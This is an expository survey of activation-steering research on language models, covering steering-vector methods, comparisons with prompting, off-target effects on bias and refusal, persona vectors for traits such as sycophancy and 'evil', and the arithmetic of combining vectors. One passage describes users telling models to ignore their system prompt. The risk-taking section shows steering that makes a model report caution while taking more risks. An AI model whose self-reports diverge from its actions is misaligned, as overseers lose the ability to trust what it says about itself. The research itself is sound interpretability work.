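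Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted a tag, such as "baseball", whenever this share passed a threshold. They matched features to tags by how well these predictions agreed with the real tags. They also required a minimum output score, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. With this selection, autoencoders scored nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting.

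Both results show that some autoencoder features are good steering vectors, but a person who wants a particular concept may not find a feature for it. The autoencoder may not have learned one, or it may have split the concept among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour doesn't give the best possible steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a classifier's weights steered about equally well, so adding these neighbours to the selection can help.

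### Better training for steering vectors

Some of the benchmark's creators also improved the trained vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction. One response, y⁺, contains the concept, and the other, y, does not. With the vector added, training increases

Δ⁺ = β log p(y⁺) / |y⁺| − log p(y) / |y|

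where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is larger when the unsteered model finds y⁺ improbable, which is common, since few answers to programming questions mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Training also increases a matching quantity, Δ⁻, which favours the ordinary response when the activations have no positive projection on the vector. The same vector thus learns to add the concept and, when projected out, to remove it.

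RePS vectors averaged 0.720 over the four settings, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. Wu and colleagues also trained vectors with the ordinary objective but drew the coefficient at random at each step, so the vectors had to work at many strengths. These averaged 0.650, which suggests that preference pairs account for less than half of the gain over ReFT-r1. Both kinds of vector also benefited from an extensive search for good training settings.

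Earlier trained vectors had often failed because they were trained with a fixed coefficient of 1. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the coefficient together with the direction, so it doesn't need tuning for each concept afterwards. They also analyze how to keep both learning at a useful rate as activations get wider. If an activation has n numbers, each of a size around 1, and the direction starts with a length of about 1, the direction's entries are only about 1/√n. The coefficient must then start at around √n for the push to be comparable in size to the activation. The learning rates for the coefficient and the direction should also be inversely proportional.

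Bao and colleagues also add the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. They don't edit the response's activations directly, but attention carries the effect there from the prompt. On the benchmark, this worked better than steering every token. It also did less damage to the model's general abilities when the two methods were equally resistant to attempts to suppress the concept.

### The output vectors of single neurons

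A model's weights contain many candidate steering vectors. As the edit to Qwen showed, an MLP adds a weighted sum of fixed columns to the residual stream, with one column for each neuron, weighted by that neuron's activation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so researchers had mostly given up on interpreting single neurons, and this problem was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

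Shone and Dunlap (2026) argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons look less confusing if one examines what they add to the stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a prompt about a password cracker and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name John, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

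*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used these columns as steering vectors. It chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The columns steered several open models about as well as vectors from trained methods, without training or labelled examples. As detectors, the neurons did better than a keyword search for harmful text but usually worse than trained classifiers. This is the reverse of the classifier's result on the Stanford benchmark, but it fits the same explanation. A neuron's column is by construction something the model writes into its stream, whereas a classifier's weights only have to read from it.

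### Where the comparison with prompting stands

By 2026, learned methods had overtaken prompting on the benchmark, but those using a single fixed vector per concept mostly had not. RePS vectors beat prompting in only one of the four original settings, scoring 0.756 against 0.698 at layer 10 of the smaller model. When Wu and colleagues tested 100 concepts on the newer Gemma 3 models, prompting scored 1.486 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 1.547 in the 27-billion-parameter one, while RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. Larger models did not close the gap, presumably because they also follow instructions better.

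HyperSteer, a 2025 method, now ranks first on the leaderboard. It trains a second network to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector. Its average of 0.917 covers only two settings, in which prompting averages 0.903. It beats prompting only on concepts the second network saw in training. On new concepts, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934 in the two models, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091.

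A nonlinear method has since beaten prompting on new concepts too. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network that reads the description c and the current activations, and then moves the activations in N small steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) u(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The network computes u, the direction and speed of each step, and T sets the overall strength. If u depended only on the concept, the method would be ordinary addition with a coefficient of T. With three steps and the same T for every concept, it scored 1.015 in the smaller model and 1.113 in the larger one, only 0.022 above prompting in the larger model.

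Jin and colleagues found that the activations followed curved paths that differed between tokens, and took this as evidence that good steering can't be linear. Their tests suggest that the curves only partly explain the method's results. With a single step, the method still scored 0.837 in the smaller model, above the 0.762 for prompting. The amount of training data also mattered, since the method overtook prompting only after training on between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. For the smaller model, the network has 98 million parameters, while a steering vector has 2,304 numbers.

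Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This objection matters for judging how well researchers understand activations, but not for someone who only wants a response about apple trees. In *On representation steering* (2025), the benchmark's lead author recommends starting any work on steering with a simple prompting baseline.

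Prompting does worse when a user works against it. Wu and colleagues took 20 rules about the form of a response and tried to stop the models from following them, while the user told the models to ignore their system prompt. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a system prompt before the user's message scored 0.275, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. Users could override the system prompt more easily in larger models, but a user's message can't switch off a vector. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the layer. The vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31, compared with 0.561 for the system prompt. Without such attacks, prompting was better at suppressing concepts in every model.

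## Side effects of steering for social bias, character and risk-taking

*AxBench* scored each steered response on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, so a vector for apple trees that also made the model more hostile to immigration could have earned a perfect score. Anthropic had looked for such off-target effects in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Later studies of character traits and risk-taking found side effects that tests of general knowledge don't detect, and vectors that change a model's descriptions of itself but not its behavior.

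### Steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 the company briefly let the public chat with a version of the model with this feature turned up. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Turning up the feature had the effect expected from its label, but a few striking answers can't show how often that happens or what else changes.

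Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a more systematic test of 29 features, most with labels about social bias or politics, such as "gender bias awareness" and "pro-life, anti-abortion". The team multiplied each feature's direction by a steering factor between −20 and 20 and added the result to the residual stream, over both the user's question and the model's answer.

The team measured capability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They used BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias, including age, disability and religion. A typical BBQ question describes people from two social groups and asks which of them did something. Often the text doesn't reveal the answer, so the right choice is "unknown", and choosing the stereotyped person counts as bias. The team also used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The model answered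 each question ten times, so small differences may be noise.

For all 29 features, steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on MMLU accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply below −5 and above 5, and the range was similar for PubMedQA. Since features as different as Asian food and political neutrality had the same limits, the loss probably depended more on the strength of steering than on which feature was steered.

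The sample outputs in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) show the decline. Without steering, some of the model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and" used "he" and others used "she". With the gender bias feature set to 5, the completion used "she" and added that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At 12, the output did not continue the sentence and was instead about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

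### Off-target effects at moderate strengths

When steered between −5 and 5, some features changed the answers as their labels suggest. Raising the pro-life feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. Raising a political neutrality feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split between the two sides.

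Other effects were unexpected. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed them by only 3.9%. Raising the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active on text about age.

Instructions in the prompt had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the unsteered model to hold various views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. Telling it to hold various views on immigration likewise changed its answers about abortion. The model therefore seems to link the two issues even without edits to its activations, possibly because people's opinions on them are correlated in its training text. Prompts could also have unexpected effects on their own topic. Telling the model to oppose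 abortion strongly produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than telling it to oppose abortion generally (83%).

Raising either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias on BBQ. At a factor of 5, the second feature reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without changing BBQ accuracy. The neutrality feature lowered accuracy slightly. It may have made the model answer "unknown" more often, which would make it show less bias of every kind but also cause mistakes on questions whose text reveals the answer.

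### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated method for finding directions that represent character traits, which they called persona vectors. Their main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The user supplies only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of contrasting system prompts, a set of questions, and instructions for a judge model that scores the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains that one prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other may simply ask the model to be helpful.

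The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Each response's activations are averaged over all its tokens, and the persona vector is the mean for responses with the trait minus the mean for responses without it. The vector comes from free text, which is also what it is meant to change, whereas Panickssery and colleagues' vectors came from a single answer letter.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made such vectors for 53 traits in two open models. Traits that a model already showed strongly, such as being goal-oriented, barely increased with steering. The largest gains were for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. The models differed most on the 19 general character traits. Steering clearly increased 16 of them in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which either showed the others by default or resisted steering towards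 them. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in different models, but this seems less true of character traits.

Subtracting a persona vector while a model runs can remove knowledge along with the trait. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector at every layer with a coefficient of 2 returned hallucination to its original level, but it also reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU accuracy. Chen and Arditi suggest that new facts and invented ones are similar for the model, since its original training didn't prepare it to say either.

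The side effects also depend on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.3 70B for honesty lowered MMLU accuracy by about 3 points with one method and 16 with another. The second method steers only tokens whose projections fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, but many neutral tokens also fell on that side and were steered unnecessarily.

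### Adding the vector during training

Chen and Arditi had more success with preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward hallucination, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights as much in that direction. With a coefficient of 1.25, hallucination stayed at its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79%, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

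A model's other behavior can change even when its MMLU score does not. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with three models and also tested whether the models refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned the models on data that encourages hallucination, with the vector's coefficient set at values from 0 to 3. The table compares the results at 0 and 3. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model complied with.

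| Model | Attack success, 0 | Attack success, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Hallucination itself fell much less and stayed at 70% or more in every model, while MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests. The vector therefore affected refusal more than hallucination. One possible reason is that admitting ignorance and refusing a harmful request are both ways of declining to answer, so the vector may partly represent a willingness to answer anything.

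This welcome side effect may mostly have reversed damage done by the fine-tuning data. Llama models fine-tuned on hallucinations complied with 61% of the harmful requests, compared with only 8% for those fine-tuned on sycophantic data, so the hallucination data had probably weakened refusal. Preventative steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe prompts of XSTest. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

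### What a model reports about risk and what it does

Researchers often check a character vector by asking the steered model about itself, which assumes that its answers and its actions change together. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They applied the same steering while a model filled in a questionnaire and, in a separate session, while it performed a task. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

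In one task, the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing how many carry a loss. In the other, it decides how many times to pump a balloon, earning more with each pump but nothing if the balloon bursts. One questionnaire covers general personality and never mentions risk. The other asks how likely the model would be to do risky things in areas such as gambling, health and recreation.

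The team made steering vectors in nine ways:

- Two came from instructions for the task. One was a command to take maximum risks, and the other was a statement of intent to follow a gain-seeking strategy.
- Two came from the model's own choices. The team separated card layouts on which the model tended to turn many cards from those on which it turned few, then used either a difference of means or a classifier.
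- Three came from descriptions of a risk-taking person. They used risks in different areas of life, thrill-seeking, and the persona-vector method.
- Two came from the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. One used phrases for all five traits together, and the other summed five separate trait vectors.

To measure an effect, the team compared the log-odds of risky answers, L, under a push toward risk and an equal push away from it:

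swing = L(+α) − L(−α)

Each swing is measured in standard deviations of the swings from eight random directions in the same model. An effect counted only if it differed from the random average by more than 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction. The table gives the median swings.

| Source of the vector | Tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
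| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from descriptions and personality profiles made models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. They passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations with tasks, even at eight times the usual strength. Vectors from the models' own choices made models take more risks without making them describe themselves as risk-takers.

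The vectors made from choices don't seem to represent a general willingness to take risks either, because a vector made from one task kept only 7% of its effect when applied to the other. A card vector may partly represent favourable odds, since the layouts on which a model turns many cards presumably also differ in their odds from those on which it turns few.

The vectors from task instructions affected both the tasks and the questionnaires, but their effect on the tasks came largely from the instructions' wording. The instruction to take risks included the phrase "flip as many cards as possible", so its vector may simply push the model towards large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues, including quantities and response formats, and projected them out of the steering vectors. The vectors from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect on the tasks,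 while those from instructions kept only 32%, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random directions.

The directions that changed task scores were nearly orthogonal to those that changed questionnaire answers. A vector kept 92–102% of its effect after everything it shared with the other group was removed. The experiment is limited because the task scores come from the probabilities of single answers, not from a series of decisions, and because the models gave only about 4% of their probability to the permitted answers in the balloon task.

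### Changing the report and the behaviour together

If the two directions are nearly orthogonal, adding them might change both outputs. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a unit vector B, which changes behaviour, with a unit vector S, which changes self-report:

v = [(1 − β) B + s β S] / ‖(1 − β) B + s β S‖

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was either 1 or −1. For example, if B and S are orthogonal and β is 0.5, each contributes a component of length 0.71. If β is 0.3, the components are 0.92 for B and 0.39 for S. Increasing one component reduces the other because the total length is fixed.

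With s = 1, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall (69–89% depending on the model). A model could therefore report more caution while taking more risks. The researchers counted only the direction of each change, however small, so the directions would match about half the time by chance.

Combining the vectors worked less well when their effects overlapped. Some behaviour vectors also slightly raised self-reported risk, which made it harder to move behaviour and self-reports in opposite directions. The success rate was 3.8 points lower for each additional unit of this side effect. Projecting out the geometric overlap between the vectors hardly changed the success rates, so the shared effect probably arises in later layers.

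### Separating the causes of side effects

Steering can have an unexpected effect because the vector's label is wrong. Anthropic's feature labels, like those in *AxBench*, come from the text that activates a feature, so steering with a feature for discussions of bias may increase or reduce bias. Vectors made from labelled examples can also be mislabelled. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector meant to make Gemma 3 4B favour correct answers on BBQ. The vector instead favoured whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, even when that answer was wrong.

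A vector with an accurate label can also affect related concepts, because the training examples mix them. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), hardly any training examples were warm but not sycophantic, so the data gave little basis for separating warmth from sycophancy. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering toward nervousness made a model more careless, by 18% of the effect on nervousness.

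A large push along any concept direction can also do general damage by moving activations outside their usual range. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering toward unusual behaviour can make text quality collapse while MMLU scores and perplexity still look normal.

The standard control for general damage is a random vector of equal length. The experimenter draws each entry of a vector g from a bell curve and rescales the result:

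r = ‖c v‖ g / ‖g‖

To test whether the size of the steering push c v is enough to lower MMLU accuracy, the experimenter adds a vector r of the same length but in a random direction, at the same layer and tokens. The test is repeated with several random vectors, since any single one could happen to have an effect. If they lower accuracy as much as the steering vector does, the size of the push is enough to explain the loss. If they have no effect, the loss depends on the steering vector's direction.

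This comparison works only if the random vectors are exactly as long as the steering vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues scale each push by how much activations vary along its direction. If they did this separately for the random vectors, as their published procedure implies, those vectors were probably shorter than the steering vectors, because activations usually vary less along a random direction. The controls would then have been too weak, making the effects of the steering vectors look larger. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this problem by making every push the same fraction of the activation's length. It also requires that the direction for a competing concept reverse the effect.

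Even a random vector of the same length as the steering vector may disturb the model too little to be a fair control, because it points mostly along directions that the later layers hardly use. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead shuffle the labels of the training examples and compute the difference of means as usual. The resulting vector comes from real activations but has no systematic connection to the concept.

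Steering in both directions can also help distinguish general damage, which should lower accuracy either way, from the effect of a related concept, which should change sign. By this test, Claude's loss of accuracy on MMLU beyond ±5 looks like damage, and the increase in age bias from −5 to 5 looks like an effect of the feature's direction. Anthropic did not report results for random vectors, which would have made the distinction clearer.

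### Measuring many side effects at once

Side effects are common even when the text remains fluent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and steered each behaviour they could reliably change. They limited the steering strength so that perplexity rose by at most 20%. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. In a small control test, a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so general damage to the model can't explain most of these effects.

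One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects. Many vectors made answers either more elaborate or more terse, which changed scores for initiative, examples and depth of explanation together. Differences in response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so length alone does not account for this pattern.

The side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry, because it doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. A vector nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

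Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a push changes on its way through the model. They used ordinary, unsteered text to fit a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe rⱼ to detect each behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering with vᵢ is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it predicted the correct direction in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting their size, which depended mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour was to steering in general.

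Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and text quality. In the two Gemma 2 models from *AxBench*, side effects generally grew with steering strength, and any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, but steering in the opposite direction removed the gains or turned them into losses. This suggests that the changes came from related concepts rather than from damage to the model.

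Side effects were also larger when prompts were not in English. Yang and colleagues made difference-of-means vectors for Gemma 2 2B and tested them on prompts in English and four other languages. The vectors raised the concept score by almost the same amount, 0.314 in English and 0.309 on average in the other languages. But the loss in relevance to the instruction rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points out of 2, and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

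## Summing behaviours in one model

The simplest way to steer a model for two attributes at once is to add both steering vectors to the same activation. Each vector can then also affect the attribute that the other targets. Part of this interference follows from the angle between the vectors, so an experimenter can calculate it before the model generates any text.

### The projection arithmetic of a sum

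Let a and b be two directions of length one with cosine similarity c, so that a · b = c. Adding both to an activation changes its projection on a by

(a + b) · a = 1 + c

and its projection on b by the same amount. If the directions are orthogonal, each projection rises by 1, as it would without the other vector. If c is negative, the two pushes partly cancel, and if it is positive, they reinforce each other.

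*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these similarities for five conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding each once leaves a push of only 0.55 along each. Casual and empathetic had a similarity of 0.46, which gives a push of 1.46. The concise and expert vectors were almost as opposed as the same team's vectors for honesty and dishonesty, which had an average similarity of about −0.52.

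To restore a push of 1 on both directions, the coefficients α and β must satisfy

α + cβ = 1 and cα + β = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that α and β are equal, so both are 1 / (1 + c). The combined push then has length √(2 / (1 + c)).

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Push on each, both added once | Coefficient that restores 1 | Length of the restored sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
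| Any orthogonal pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

The last column matters because adding a long vector damages the generated text. Restoring the full push along both the concise and expert directions takes a combined vector almost twice as long as either one alone. If the similarity between two directions were −0.9, each coefficient would have to be 10, and the sum would be 4.5 times as long as a single vector.

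With more vectors, each attribute has its own equation, and every coefficient depends on all the cosine similarities. If n vectors all have the same similarity c to each other, adding each once gives a push of 1 + (n − 1)c along each. With three vectors and c = −0.45, that would be only a tenth of the intended push.

Some experimenters average the vectors instead of adding them, which divides their sum by the number of vectors, n. Averaging five orthogonal vectors, for example, applies each at a fifth of its original strength. The average points in the same direction as the sum, so averaging weakens steering only if the experimenter doesn't multiply the coefficient by n to compensate.

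Unequal lengths can do more harm. When Ghasemi and colleagues made vectors for character traits in the same model, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Suppose one vector has length 1, another has length 2.8, and their cosine similarity is −0.45. Adding both changes the projection on the first direction by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so the activation moves away from the first attribute even though that attribute's vector was added. Scaling the vectors to the same length prevents this reversal.

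The similarity between two vectors also changes from layer to layer. Ghasemi and colleagues found pairs of tones whose vectors were nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the choice of layer affects how the vectors interfere.

### Plain sums of tones

This arithmetic is exact only at the layer where the vectors are added to the stream. To test the effect on the text, Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B toward every combination of one, two or three of the five tones. They used difference-of-means vectors and chose the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. A judge model then scored the text from 0 to 10 on each target tone.

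Steering raised the average score from 3.80 to 5.75 with one tone, from 5.06 to 5.72 with two, and from 5.22 to 5.49 with three. Although the average rose, the score for the tone that benefited least fell by an average of 0.08 points with two tones and 0.99 with three. Coherence stayed about the same, at 86 to 88 out of 100, so incoherent text doesn't explain the smaller gains.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger combinations because their unsteered scores are higher, which leaves less room to improve. These scores rise from 3.80 to 5.22 with combination size, even though each tone appears equally often at every size, so the judge probably scores a tone differently when it rates several together.

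Some of the conflict may also come from the tones themselves. The judge's definition of an expert answer includes technical vocabulary, references to research and detailed analysis, which take space. No choice of coefficients can produce a very short answer with many references. This may partly explain the negative cosine similarity between the concise and expert directions.

### Merging five vectors in Llama 2

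The first systematic attempt to steer for several behaviours was less successful still. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat. They tested five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, wealth-seeking, political sycophancy, and myopia, which here means preferring sooner rewards. In one myopia question, the model chooses between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 a month later.

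They made each vector from 500 questions and measured how often the model's answers to other questions matched the behaviour. To find each vector's best layer and coefficient, they tried eight layers and 14 strengths in both directions. They rejected a setting if more than 5% of outputs weren't valid answers, or if the model gave the same answer over 95% of the time. The matching answers were evenly split between the two options, so always picking A would match the behaviour half the time and show no preference for or against it.

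Four of the vectors, each used alone at layer 15, changed the answers in both directions by varying amounts. The sycophancy vector had hardly any effect.

Van der Weij and colleagues then merged the five vectors in eight ways. They multiplied each vector either by its own best coefficient or by 1, took either the sum or the mean, and either added or subtracted the result. Most of the effects shrank, disappeared or reversed:

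- For wealth seeking, no merged vector kept a substantial effect.
- For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally made anti-immigration answers rarer, and subtracting it made them more common.
- For myopia, there were substantial effects in the intended direction. Adding the weighted sum even worked better than the myopia vector alone, but subtracting the weighted sum also made myopic answers more common.

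Some merged vectors also made the model give almost the same answer to every question.

The experiment tested eight merged vectors, but they covered only three lines through the activation, at a few points each. A mean is a fifth of the corresponding sum, so it lies on the same line. The unweighted versions all share one line, and the weighted versions add two more because the best coefficients for adding and subtracting differed. Van der Weij and colleagues accept that another way of merging might work better.

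The weights may have caused some of the trouble. For subtraction at layer 15, the search had chosen a coefficient of −5 for sycophancy and between −0.5 and −2 for the others. No setting had much effect on sycophancy, so the results gave little basis for choosing a small coefficient. If the five vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the sycophancy vector, which did almost nothing by itself, would account for 80% of the squared length of the weighted sum. Van der Weij and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors or report their cosine similarities, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure came from weights, lengths or angles.

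### One vector per layer

Their other approach added each vector at a different layer: myopia at layer 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15. They multiplied all five vectors by a single coefficient.

This worked better, though unevenly. The effects on myopia and wealth seeking were about as large as with single vectors. Steering for or against immigration worked only at small coefficients, where agreeableness moved the wrong way. Sycophancy again barely changed. Large coefficients pushed all the scores toward 0.5, the score of a model that always gives the same answer. At coefficients of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

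Van der Weij and colleagues concluded that adding the vectors at separate layers disturbs each vector's pattern less than merging them does. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers, because they tried 81 values of the global coefficient with separate layers and only a handful of strengths for the merged vectors. They also kept the order of the behaviours fixed, so it's unclear whether the two that worked well were helped by entering the stream first.

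Adding the vectors at separate layers does not prevent cancellation either. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so by layer 15 the stream may contain most of each of the five vectors. Using separate layers does let the layers in between respond to the early vectors before the later ones are added, and it adds each vector at the layer it came from.

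A vector for layer 15 is computed from unsteered activations, but during combined steering it is added to activations that four earlier pushes have already shifted. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected this to weaken steering but saw little sign of it. However, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that trains each new vector on activations that already contain the earlier pushes. Without this step, the success rate for setting several personality traits together dropped significantly.

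### Language and conciseness in four models

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier attempts to sum directions had failed because the layers and strengths were badly chosen. They steered for output language, conciseness and a safety-related behaviour in two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion).

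All their vectors are differences of means, taken from the last token before the model's answer and scaled to length one. For language, they compared 260 English sentences with 260 in each of nine other languages. For conciseness, they used 540 pairs of prompts, identical except that one prompt in each pair ended with an instruction such as "Be concise."

They first tested each attribute alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers, and the other two attributes generally worked best at the second. For German and conciseness in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined edit was

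h₆ → h₆ + 4 v_German and h₁₄ → h₁₄ + 6 v_concise

where the subscripts of h are layer numbers. In the Qwen models, the strengths were between 40 and 80, because the vectors, before scaling, were much longer than in the Llama models.

The team scored language as the share of answers that a classifier assigned to the target language with more than 95% confidence. Conciseness was the relative reduction in length, so cutting an answer from 400 tokens to 100 scores 0.75. A judge model scored relevance. The final score was the harmonic mean of these three scores.

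Steering could produce two attributes at once, but whether it scored higher than instructions in the prompt depended on the pair. For language and the safety-related behaviour, steering scored higher on average in all four models. It generally scored lower for language and conciseness, and the results for that pair varied more between languages. The smallest Llama model did worst on this pair and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did best.

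One of Kang and colleagues' successful examples shows how little information such an answer can contain. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama model how vaccinations protect people and communities, and what herd immunity is. The steered model replied in slightly ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The reply is concise and in German, but it leaves out herd immunity.

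With all three attributes, steering again scored higher than prompting in every model, but the results varied more between languages than they did with either pair of attributes. This comparison makes steering look better than it is, because the models often declined to follow the instructions for the safety-related behaviour, which made prompting a weak baseline. To score conciseness, the team compared the length of every model's answers with the length of the smallest Llama model's answers, so a model that naturally writes less would score higher.

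A more general weakness of the scoring is that the team averaged each measure over all the answers before taking the harmonic mean, so no single answer needs to have both attributes. Suppose half of a model's answers are in German at full length, and the other half are in English at a quarter of the length. If all are relevant, the scores are 0.5 for language, 0.375 for conciseness and 1 for relevance, and their harmonic mean is 0.53. The model would get a middling score without writing one concise answer in German. *AxBench* took the harmonic mean for each response instead, which would give each of these answers zero.

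The experiment shows that adding vectors can work in several models when each vector has a suitable layer and strength, but not that the vectors need separate layers. Conciseness and the safety-related behaviour shared a layer in all four models, so Kang and colleagues summed those two vectors at that layer in the three-way test. They didn't test that pair without the language vector, or with the language vector moved to the same layer.

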